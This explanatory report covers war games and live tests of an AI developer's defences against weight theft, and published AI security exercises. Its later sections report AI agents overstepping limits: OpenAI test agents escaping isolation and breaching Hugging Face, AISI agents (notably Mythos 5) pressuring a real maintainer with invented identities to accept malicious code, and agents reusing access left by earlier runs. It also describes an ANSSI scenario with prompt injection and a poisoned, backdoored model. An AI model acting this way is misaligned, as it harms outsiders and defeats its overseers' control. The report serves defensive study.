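Withholding information makes a game realistic only if the real staff would lack it too. Rubel describes a large game in which a shared map showed several enemy units as one symbol. The umpires fell behind, so units that the blue commanders had destroyed stayed on the map, and the commanders stopped trusting it altogether. Because the game itself caused their distrust, it was not evidence of how they would treat a real map. The example developer could make the same mistake if its mock alert screen lacked a log that an analyst would normally open in seconds. Its game designers therefore list each fact the blue team might ask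 for, who would have it, and how long it would take to find.

Blue players also know the game is about theft, so they will suspect everything. The control team can reduce this effect by mixing in innocent alerts, most of them copied from the company's records.

The timing of turns can also give away secrets. Many games move in steps: the players decide, the umpires rule and the clock jumps forward. Others run continuously at a fixed ratio, such as half an hour of play for each day in the scenario. The developer uses steps of a week while the red team prepares and steps of a few hours when something happens on the network. Weuve and colleagues describe a computer game in which a naval officer exploited such a change. He kept his radars off until the computer switched from two-minute turns to 30-second turns, because he knew then that missiles were on their way. The developer's control team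 therefore switches to short turns for harmless alerts too.

A trial run will expose many of these problems. Burns recommends an early test in which the designers play a rough version themselves, then a full test with all the equipment, and finally a rehearsal. Outsiders should take part in the full test, because people who built a game tend to underestimate how long newcomers need.

### One turn of the example developer's game

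By the fourth turn, the red team has spent $140,000 and has a stolen login belonging to a contractor who maintains the cluster's cooling equipment. The contractor knows nothing about it, so this is still an attack by outsiders.

The red players consider copying the weights from the main store, looking for a less protected copy, or waiting for Saturday's maintenance, when more activity would look normal. They reject the main store because its limit of one megabyte per second means the transfer would take 23 days, and they reject waiting because the contractor might change the password. After 20 minutes, they decide to look for a less protected copy. They log in at 2:10 on a Tuesday morning and start searching.

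At 2:15, both blue teams receive an alert that the contractor's account has logged in from an unfamiliar device and opened 40 folders. The contractor often works at night and told the company last week that its engineers were getting new laptops.

The team under the present rules also has three options: suspend the account, telephone the contractor, or keep watching. The analyst wants to suspend the account. A colleague objects that the contractor is replacing a pump, and that losing remote control of the cooling might halt training, at a cost of $50,000. They try to reach the operations manager, but the control team rules that nobody answers. After 35 minutes of discussion, they decide to wait until the contractor's office opens at 8:00, assuming that the new laptops explain the alert.

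Meanwhile, the control team has to decide what the red team finds and whether anyone notices.

| Ruling | Source | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in operations answers the telephone | The on-call list, which has no one from operations on it at night | Ring the number one night |
| The account can read a test copy of the weights on another server | A list of permissions, two months old | Log in with a similar account |
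| The copy leaves at 20 megabytes per second | The server's settings | Send out a dummy file |
| The copying sets off no second alert before 8:00 | Three assessors and a die | Send out a dummy file and watch the alarms |

No record can settle the last ruling, so the control team uses the assessors' estimates of the chance of a second alert. These are 20%, 30% and 70%, which average 40%, so a roll of 1 to 4 on a ten-sided die would produce an alert. The die shows 7, so there is no second alert. The assessor who said 70% has used the same monitoring product elsewhere and assumes that the company has lowered its alarm threshold, while the other two assume that nobody has changed it. Because the average hides this useful disagreement, the control team records all three figures and both assumptions, along with a note that the roll is not evidence about the alarm.

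The red team starts copying at 2:40. By 8:00 it has had 19,200 seconds, so it has

19,200 s × 20 MB/s = 384,000 MB, or 384 gigabytes

That is about 19% of the two-terabyte file. A complete copy would take nearly 28 hours, so the blue team can still prevent the theft if it suspends the account when the contractor's office opens. If it accepts a vague reassurance and waits another day, it will lose the weights.

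In the fourth turn, the blue team with authority to act suspends the account at 2:25, before any copying begins. In the second turn, the same team suspended a genuine engineer's account and lost $50,000 of training time. A report that mentioned only the fourth turn would omit this cost of the new policy.

### Collecting the data and debriefing the players

Before play, the designers write a data-collection plan that matches each research question to something note-takers can record. To learn how long decisions take, note-takers record when each alert arrives and when the team acts, in both real time and scenario time. To learn why a team waits, they record its reasons, its assumptions and the options it considers, including those it rejects. A list of final moves would not show, for example, that an analyst wanted to suspend an account. The control team keeps a separate log of its rulings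 and sources.

According to Weuve and colleagues, Downes-Martin estimated that 90% of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless someone records it immediately. A general conversation about how the day went is a poor way to record it, particularly if the most senior person speaks first.

The developer starts its debrief while the two sides are still apart. Each player writes down, alone, what they believed at each decision and what would have changed their mind. The control team then reveals what the other side was doing, and the players challenge any rulings they find implausible. The analyst writes that a second alert would have changed their mind. That makes the die roll important, so the control team replays the turn with an alert. This time the blue team suspends the account at 4:00.

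Weuve and colleagues compare good analysis of a war game to writing history, and say that it yields "issues raised, not lessons learned". The example developer's game has raised two issues that the company can check within a day: nobody with authority is reachable at night, and contractors may be able to read a second copy of the weights.

### How war games go wrong, and what to do about it

A working group of experienced gamers asked some of its members how they would rig a war game to deceive the people relying on it. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) lists their answers, which include letting the sponsor lead the blue team, appointing advocates of the idea being tested as umpires, and leaving cyberattacks out of a game about missile targeting. Many of these things also happen without intent to deceive, when people are sure they already know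 the answer.

**Sponsor influence.** Downes-Martin watched a senior officer and a member of the sponsor's staff force changes on a major game halfway through, over the director's objections. Analysts could then no longer compare play before and after the changes. Warning signs include an objective that begins with "demonstrate" and a sponsor who wants to approve the umpires. The first safeguard is a short statement of objectives, signed before the design begins. If someone insists on a change during play, the director should explain the likely damage and record in the final report who asked for the change and what it affected.

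Downes-Martin and colleagues would let sponsors play on the red team, but not play on the blue team or serve as umpires. In a small company, this rule can conflict with the need to have real decision-makers play, because the head of security may be both the obvious sponsor and an essential blue player. The example developer avoids the conflict by making its finance director the sponsor.

There is reason to suspect that the red team is too weak if its players are junior staff with an hour's preparation, if the blue team has defences that a real attacker could discover but the red team cannot, or if the umpires repeatedly forbid the red team's best ideas. Besides recruiting skilled attackers, the developer can log every action that the control team forbids, with the reason, and have an outsider read the log. The outsider should also check whether the red team is too strong, because a team that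 never runs short of money or undiscovered software flaws no longer represents an OC3 attacker.

Weuve and colleagues say one sign of a scripted game is that it breaks down when somebody plays to win. Sometimes the sponsor wants a particular ending, but the timetable can have the same effect. Rubel points out that military games, unlike chess games, have to finish by a fixed deadline, so directors skip ahead to the phase they want to see and assume decisions that the players never made. He would rather let a game end early and schedule another to continue it. Before play, the developer's control team writes out one plausible sequence in which the blue team loses and one in which the red team fails. If it cannot write both, the design needs more work.

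**Umpires sometimes invent results, which war gamers call hand-waving.** Rubel's example is an umpire who assumes that a marine brigade can join up with its equipment at sea, although nobody has shown that it can. Time pressure makes this more likely. In one large Naval War College game, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move, and Burns and colleagues report that a schedule of two moves a day leaves umpires about two hours for each. The clearest signs of hand-waving are rulings without a source and players who cannot work out why they lost. The control team should allow fewer actions per turn and write a source beside every ruling, even if it is only one assessor's guess, so that analysts can leave out any conclusion that depends on a guess.

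Umpires can invent players' decisions as well as results. Reid Pauly, a political scientist who studied the records of Cold War games, told the same forum about one in which the team playing the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons. The players had submitted a pre-emptive strike order as a contingency, but they never got to decide whether to give it. An audience member remarked that drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. The same applies to a blue team whose written plan is to halt training if it suspects a theft. If that suspicion arises during the game, the control team should ask the players whether they will really halt training.

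## What published exercises on AI security have found

The example developer built its game around its own staff and network. Governments, research institutes and AI companies have run exercises with a wider range of participants, and several have published accounts. In some exercises, attackers corrupt an AI system or break into the company that supplies it. In others, attackers use AI against targets such as a port, a bank or a power grid. A developer worried about its own network would learn most from the first kind, but organisers have published more about the second.

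No organiser describes its exercise as a game about stealing model weights. The closest match is a French exercise in which state hackers infiltrate an AI supplier to corrupt a model rather than copy it.

### Exercises about attacks on AI systems

On June 13, 2024, CISA held what it described as the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, working through an incident involving an AI-enabled system. OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Scale AI took part, as did the FBI, the NSA and the Departments of Defense and Justice. Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, New Zealand and Canada observed, according to CyberScoop (2024).

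The most concrete result anyone reported was knowing whom to call. In Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, Clayton Romans, an official in the CISA partnership that ran the exercise, said that it helped CISA identify the right contacts at companies and helped companies identify the right contacts in government. The exercise took four hours and involved 50 experts. A missing contact was also decisive in the example developer's own game, when nobody in operations answered the telephone.

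Lucas, a participant, doubted that missing contacts were the main problem. *Thoughts* praises the exercise but considers "information sharing" too broad a goal. Such a group can include companies that are one another's suppliers, customers and competitors, along with agencies that have very different missions. Lucas suggested that companies may already have channels for sharing information but hold back because the risks seem to outweigh the benefits. If so, better contact lists would not lead them to share more. Lucas also suspected that existing procedures could handle AI incidents, whereas other participants told Axios that an AI attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. To test this, CISA would have needed a comparison group working through an ordinary intrusion.

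CISA used its second exercise, hosted by Scale AI, to test a draft playbook with AI companies and with operators of critical infrastructure that were adopting AI. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. The finished playbook explains how companies can voluntarily report AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what CISA may do with the information. CISA promised to update it regularly. In September 2025, CISA's web page *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* still described the playbook as future work and listed a scenario for only the first exercise.

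The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI ran a larger exercise on February 11, 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. It drew 200 professionals of 20 nationalities, from 70 companies and other organisations, according to ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025). ANSSI ran the exercise because it believed AI and cybersecurity experts did not work together enough, which fits what Sinha and colleagues found in the two fields' research papers.

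ANSSI invented a supplier with two products. One is an open-source office assistant with a flaw that researchers have published. Opportunistic attackers exploit it by hiding instructions in text that the assistant reads, and extract confidential files from a finance company. The other product is a video surveillance model. State hackers already inside the supplier have poisoned the model's training data. After an airport installs the model, the hackers show its cameras a particular symbol, which activates a backdoor. This sets off a false alarm, and the airport has to evacuate.

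The supplier in this exercise corresponds to an AI developer, and the script assumed that the supplier would fail to catch the intruders. The organisers placed the infiltration in "concealed time", separate from the events that participants handled. The exercise therefore showed how people respond to a corrupted model, but not whether a supplier would catch the intruders first.

The participants raised eight issues. One was whether the supplier or the customer is responsible when a model misbehaves. Another was that investigators cannot find the fault if a model is too opaque, unless its designers planned from the start to log its decisions and any changes to it. Participants also thought that people knew and shared too little about vulnerabilities in AI systems, and that public alerts should make sense to the data scientists who have to act on them. Their recommendations included isolating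 the training environment and protecting weights against tampering and unauthorised copying. But ANSSI put ordinary security first, because an AI system is above all an information system.

ANSSI presents the recommendations as a summary of discussions that does not commit the participants or the organisers, so they are more useful as a checklist than as proof that any measure works. The agency has also published the scenario in English for others to use. The example developer could rerun it with its own staff playing the supplier, and measure time from the break-in.

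### Exercises about attacks made with AI

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND tabletop exercise, Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation, so that RAND could repeat the exercise with different people.

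In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks around the world and are taking control of factories. They haven't communicated with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

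All four groups spent the first turn debating who was behind the attack, because their response depended on it. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government that mobilised against China in the first week could therefore have alienated the partner it needed in the second week. Players asked for faster ways to attribute an attack and looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

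Shutting down machines was the other main difficulty. Every group wanted to switch off infected systems and disconnect critical infrastructure, but doubted that the government could do so selectively. The players did not know which infrastructure was most exposed, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. Any shutdown would also depend on the companies, some of them foreign, that make and run the machines. By the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

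Some points came up in only one or two runs. Two groups discussed how to address the public, and players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications network, which every plan for coordinating with companies and allies relied on. RAND could easily have missed this problem if it had held only one session, which is a good argument for running a scenario more than once.

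The agreement between groups is weaker evidence than it looks. By RAND's count, only 17 of the 50 participants across the four runs were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. The third run had one official among 12 players, and only the fourth consisted entirely of officials. The script also hid the attacker's identity, and the organisers invited players to discuss attribution, so it is unsurprising that all the groups found attribution important.

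RAND had also written both turns in advance, so the players' advice in the first turn could not change the second. The exercise therefore could not show whether any response would have worked. Smith and colleagues suggest rerunning the scenario with players who can attribute the attack quickly. If those players made much the same decisions as the earlier groups, paying for better attribution would look less urgent.

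RAND's European branch used the same two-turn format with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 1, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had funded and publicly backed the model's developer, so any action against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset.

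In the second turn, the government lost most of its influence when a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Officials had planned to put pressure on one company, but anyone could download the new model's weights and run it, so no company could withdraw it.

The European officials knew from the start what the attackers were using, but they could not agree on how serious it was. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had no earlier assessment of how exposed their critical systems were, so they could not decide which to protect first. To judge the risk from FlowGPT, they had to rely on its developer, which had reasons to play the risk down. The officials considered specific, practical warnings to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. This is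 plausible, but the sessions did not test it on the people who would receive the warnings.

Dependence on developers also exists outside the script. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that models in one of its cyber tests had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a popular online AI community, using stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws. *Red Kraken*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites this incident as one reason CSIS ran a war game for US lawmakers on July 21, 2026.

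The players came from the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* names five of them, including the Republican Michael McCaul and the Democrat Shri Thanedar. Reporters had to leave before play began so that the players could speak freely. The public record therefore consists mostly of the organiser's account and what participants chose to repeat.

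The scenario was a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan in the summer of 2027, with cyberattacks on the transport networks that American forces would need. US intelligence agencies had assessed that China was not planning an invasion that year, so this was not a forecast. The lawmakers played the US government, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played the Chinese government. CSIS had trained Red Kraken on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

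Unlike the RAND exercises, this game had a live opponent and fixed rules. Each side distributed a limited number of tokens across ten targets, called attack surfaces. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI or data, such as logistics software and misinformation. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. In the first of three moves, the lawmakers spread their tokens widely, while Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. In the second, it attacked the ports again, as well as logistics software and the IT firms that connect shippers with the military. In the third, it corrupted undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo.

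CSIS concluded that an attacker will move towards whatever the defender has left exposed. The rules made that result likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker has 20 tokens and places them after seeing the defender's. It can put all 20 on one target, so a defender who wants to be certain of losing nothing needs at least 18 on each of the ten:

10 × (20 − 2) = 180 tokens

Red Kraken was always likely to find a weak spot because it was responding to the lawmakers' choices. The rule is reasonable, since real attackers also look for weak spots, but the game was not independent evidence for it.

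Two other conclusions go further than the game could support. CSIS concluded that the exercise showed how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing, but the game included no real Chinese decisions to compare with the agent's. CSIS also has an interest in this conclusion, because it recommends that Congress fund more such games and work with think tanks like itself. McCaul said afterward that Taiwan was ill-prepared, both militarily and against cyberattacks, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). He may be right, but the tokens in the game defended American transport rather than Taiwan.

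CSIS urged Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act for the long term, because the law has been extended only for short periods. CISA's playbook for voluntary sharing is less attractive to companies if they cannot tell whether the law behind it will last.

AI companies have disclosed much less about their own exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on October 9 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately rehearsing for the public and political revolt that might follow an AI disaster. These are the "day after" rehearsals that Lawson distrusts. The executives are mainly considering an attack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The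 companies have not disclosed when the sessions took place, who played or what they learned. Curi reports that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress before they write new laws, so even a full account might contain little about how to secure a network.

Crossed Swords 2026, an exercise of NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, trains people to attack. Kovacs (2026), in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, reported its launch on November 3. The exercise combines cyber and conventional military operations, and now includes AI agents and OpenAI technology called Daybreak. Because the article covers a launch, it shows that armed forces are practising with AI agents but not how well the agents performed. The fact that they are practising matters to anyone deciding how capable a state attacker should be in a scenario.

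### Gaps in authority, information and preparation

Most of the published findings describe something the players needed but lacked. Several have a close equivalent inside a company, as the example developer's version of each question shows.

| Gap | What players lacked | Question for the example developer |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | An agreed point at which AI misuse becomes a national crisis (Shamir and colleagues) | Which alerts allow the night analyst to cut off access without asking anyone? |
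| Authority | A clear division of responsibility between supplier and customer (ANSSI) | If a customer reports strange behaviour, who can withdraw the model? |
| Information | The identity of the attacker (Smith and colleagues) | Which measures would it take whoever was responsible? |
| Information | An assessment of the model that did not come from its developer (Shamir and colleagues) | Could an outsider check its account of an incident? |
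| Preparation | A way to shut down some systems and leave others running (Smith and colleagues) | Can it isolate the weight store without halting the whole cluster? |
| Preparation | A review of which systems were most exposed (Shamir and colleagues) | Does it have a current list of every copy of the weights? |

The developer can answer most of these questions in an afternoon, whether or not the scenarios that prompted them were realistic. A crisis threshold is useful in both mild and catastrophic incidents. Findings about gaps are therefore fairly robust, even from a single session with an implausible script.

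Published exercises contain almost no probabilities. The three to five days of disruption at the ports came from the rules of a game. McCaul's estimate that China was three to five months behind the United States in AI was an opinion he already held before the exercise. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major AI event within six to 12 months, but she does not attribute that forecast to any exercise.

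The organisers were mostly not trying to estimate probabilities. RAND wanted to learn which issues players struggled with, which capabilities they wished they had and which plans they needed. Its script, like the French and European ones, began after an attack had already succeeded, so the exercises could not measure how often such attacks happen or fail.

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players wanted to shut down infected systems. If only half of similar groups would want this, the chance of seeing it in all four runs would be (½)⁴, or about 6%. So most groups of similar people, given the same script and facilitator, would probably want a shutdown. The calculation doesn't show whether real officials would order one or whether it would work.

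The example developer still has no figures for the three steps in its attack tree. It could hold more discussions about what its staff would do at each step, but it will have to let someone attempt the steps to find out how often an attacker gets through.

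## Testing the defences with live attacks

The example developer hires four testers to attempt the second step in its attack tree, getting from the company network to the weight store. The test shows whether the testers get in, whether the defenders notice, and how long everything takes.

Each tester makes five attempts, one with each of five kinds of staff or contractor account, for a total of 20 trials. Every trial starts with a working login, as an intruder would have by this step. A trial succeeds if the tester opens a marked file in the weight store within 40 working hours and before the defenders shut off the account.

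The war game had suggested that contractors could read a second, poorly protected copy of the weights. The company confirmed this with a single login and removed the contractors' access before the trials began. Otherwise, many of the trials would have measured a fault the company had already decided to fix.

| Outcome | Trials |
|---|---|
| The tester opened the file | 4 |
| The defenders shut off the account | 9 |
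| Time ran out | 7 |

The four successes took 3, 7, 11 and 26 hours. A ten-hour limit would have reduced the success rate from 20% to 10%. With no limit, some of the seven unfinished attempts might also have succeeded, for a rate of up to 11 in 20, or 55%. An OC3 group has several months, so any report of the success rate should include the time limit.

In three other trials, the monitoring raised an alert but nobody acted on it. A company that counted alerts would report 12 detections, although only nine of them led to someone being stopped. Better software would not fix the other three, because the existing software had already raised an alert.

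### Model answers, agent behaviour and the whole organisation

A model's answers to test questions can be a poor guide to how the same model will act as an agent. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed a hacking exercise from the point where an agent was about to attack a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise. They added evidence that the maintainer was real, then either let the model continue, with a simulator answering its commands, or asked it about the attack. Six of the seven models frequently continued in situations where, when asked, they said that the attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question, and was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

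Even a good test of an agent's behaviour leaves most of the company untested. Whether a criminal can steal the weights also depends on whether a former supplier's login still works, whether an alert reaches someone at night, and whether that person is authorised to act on it. The example developer's trials therefore include its accounts, analysts and procedures.

### Permission, limits and repairs

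The testers attack a replica of the office network and weight store, with a two-terabyte file of random numbers in place of the weights. The replica has the same settings as the real network, and its alerts go to the analysts who handle real ones, so the trials include the human response without endangering a training run. But engineers build the replica from the company's list of servers, so it will lack any server the company has forgotten. The testers may therefore also search the real network for stray copies of the weights, without opening them.

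The chief executive signs a document that names the testers, the systems and the dates. This permission covers only what the developer owns, so the developer must ask the owner before including the cloud provider, a contractor's laptop or a software supplier, or leave that system out. If it leaves a supplier out, the test cannot measure attacks through that supplier, and the developer will need expert estimates for them.

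The example developer's rules of engagement forbid bribes, threats, reading private messages and interfering with training. They also require testers to log what they do and report at once any flaw that a stranger could exploit. Only the control team knows the schedule, because analysts who expect an attack will watch more closely than usual. But by the tenth trial, the analysts will probably have guessed that a test is under way, so later trials may make the defences look better than they are.

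The night analyst and any member of the control team can stop a trial. They must stop it if traffic from the replica heads for an outside address, if the testers find traces of a real intruder, or if nobody can tell within 30 minutes whether an alert came from the test. The developer rehearses the shutdown before the first trial. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends such rehearsals for tests of AI agents, along with narrow permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

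If the developer fixes a flaw after the sixth trial, the remaining trials test a different system, but leaving a known flaw in a working network to get cleaner data would be irresponsible. The developer therefore repairs the real network immediately and leaves the replica unchanged until the trials are over. It then repairs the replica as well, and the testers repeat the attacks that worked. The testers also remove every account and file they created, since a real intruder could use them.

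### Reading the counts

Four successes in 20 trials give a rate of 20%, but luck could easily have produced two successes or seven. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. In the exact method, the lower limit is the rate at which four or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which four or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. If *p* is the success rate and *C*(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of 20, the upper limit solves

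Σ *C*(20, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed from *k* = 0 to 4

The upper limit is about 44%, and the matching calculation gives a lower limit of about 6%. If analysts followed this procedure in many independent test series, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

Suppose all 20 trials had failed. The managers might want to enter zero for this step, but a defence that fails one time in ten would still survive 20 trials about 12% of the time. With no successes, only an upper limit is of interest, so analysts usually put the whole 5% on that side:

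(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

A handy approximation for a series without a success is three divided by the number of trials, which here gives 15%.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 successes in 20 trials | 20% | 6% to 44% |
| 40 successes in 200 trials | 20% | 15% to 26% |
| 0 successes in 20 trials | 0% | At most 14% (one-sided) |
| 0 successes in 299 trials | 0% | At most 1% (one-sided) |

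Showing that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time takes about 300 failed attempts in a row, and few companies could pay human testers to make that many. AI agents make large numbers of attempts affordable, but only for the parts of an attack that an agent can carry out.

These limits assume that the trials are independent, that the success rate stays the same, and that the company chose the number of trials in advance. A manager who keeps running trials until ten attacks in a row have failed, and reports only those ten, will make almost any defence look good.

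Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose all four successes came with the same kind of account, a maintenance engineer's, and all four testers failed with the other four kinds. If the kind of account determines the outcome, the repeated attempts add almost nothing, and the developer has in effect seen one success among five kinds of account. The observed rate is still 20%, but the exact interval now runs from 0.5% to 72%. Using a single test team has a similar effect. Four colleagues who trained together are likely to try and miss the same things, and 20 more trials by the same people would not reveal this overlap.

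A software change during testing can make the average success rate meaningless. If an automatic update had reached the replica after ten of the twenty trials, and all four successful attacks had come before it, the success rate would be 40% before the update and zero after. The combined 20% would describe neither version. The ten failed attacks after the update would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 26% at the one-sided limit, so the developer could not yet conclude that the update had solved the problem.

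### How testers differ from real attackers

The testers are similar in skill to an OC3 group but have less time and freedom. They are much less like a state, which has far more people and time and can bribe an engineer, break into a supplier's factory or use a software flaw it has kept secret for years. The testers must obey the law and stop when the money runs out. If all 20 trials had failed, the 14% limit would apply to people like them, working for 40 hours under the same rules. More trials would narrow the range for such testers but would not make the result more informative about a state.

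A prepared test range, a simulated network built for practising attacks, can instead overstate an attacker's chances. Its designers normally make sure there is a route to the goal, whereas a real network may not have one that the attacker can find. They may also leave out the analysts who would interrupt the attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, according to a summary of the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The exact 95% confidence interval for three in ten is 7% to 65%, so the rate is very uncertain even before adjusting for differences between the range and a real network.

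Since attackers now use AI agents, a realistic test should often include them. In 2026, agents in two such tests attacked outsiders who had not agreed to take part.

### OpenAI's test and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. It switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and ran them in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The models got out through an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed timeline.

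| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the test, and the on-call team advises that it need not stop |
| July 5 to 7 | After the software service fails, responders find that agents had taken control of it. They rebuild it, and testing resumes |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's working systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a breach |
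| July 19 to 20 | After another alert, OpenAI stops the test and connects its agents to the breach |

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not yet know which AI model was behind it, as the software developer Simon Willison notes. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found that the agents held credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced in response to the breach. This is good evidence that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

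The monitoring raised an alert two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, so the more serious failure was in the response. Staff traced the activity to an authorised test and let it continue. In an ordinary live attack test, that explanation is often enough, because human testers know where they must stop. With agents, staff also needed to check whether the test was still within its limits. OpenAI now expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

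OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident. A surprise drill with a different kind of escape would be stronger evidence that the monitoring works.

OpenAI blocked the known routes and resumed testing on July 7, but agents were on the internet the next day. On July 19, agents running a different model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the software service. Before restarting a test, a company should have someone try to get around the new blocks and search for anything earlier agents left behind.

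The escape also spoiled the measurement. Agents from separate runs had shared their findings in messages, so their attempts were not independent. They were also looking for the answers online, and copying an answer does not show that an agent can work it out. No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, which made up about 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit". Testers could remove some of the pressure on agents by checking that tasks are solvable and letting them report when they are stuck.

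The breach is strong evidence that AI agents can break into a real company's systems without a person directing each step. But it doesn't show how often such attacks happen, and OpenAI's usual safeguards were absent. In preliminary experiments that used the instructions and software surrounding one of OpenAI's coding products, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the test fell by more than 99%.

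### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not need to escape. It wanted the test to reflect what a capable human attacker could do, and it had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, but some turned to real people and organisations to try to solve it. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

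On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had begun on July 25 but went undetected because nobody had set up monitoring to watch the test itself as it ran. A company that reported only the one-hour response would leave out most of the delay.

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the test's scope |
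|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 |

The overall rate is 8%, but for Mythos 5 it is 21%. The exact confidence interval for Mythos 5 is about 10% to 36%, but this assumes that its 43 runs were independent. They were not, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI catalogued 19 separate actions in the ten runs and warned that they clustered into a few connected behaviours. Counting them as independent events would greatly overstate the evidence.

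AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet against real people. It had also misconfigured some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task within the intended limits. Neither fault fully explains what happened, since agents also left the scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Better instructions would probably have helped, but Järviniemi and colleagues found them unreliable. In their simulated replays, Mythos 5 continued the attack in three of 25 runs (exact confidence interval about 3% to 31%) even with an added section telling it not to. AISI (2026) therefore wants test environments to prevent harm however the model behaves.

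AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. It then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs them. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. By October 1, AISI could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

A test meant to run offline can still reach the internet if no one checks the connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found only three of the cases, because the search missed a set of transcripts from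 runs that also had internet access.

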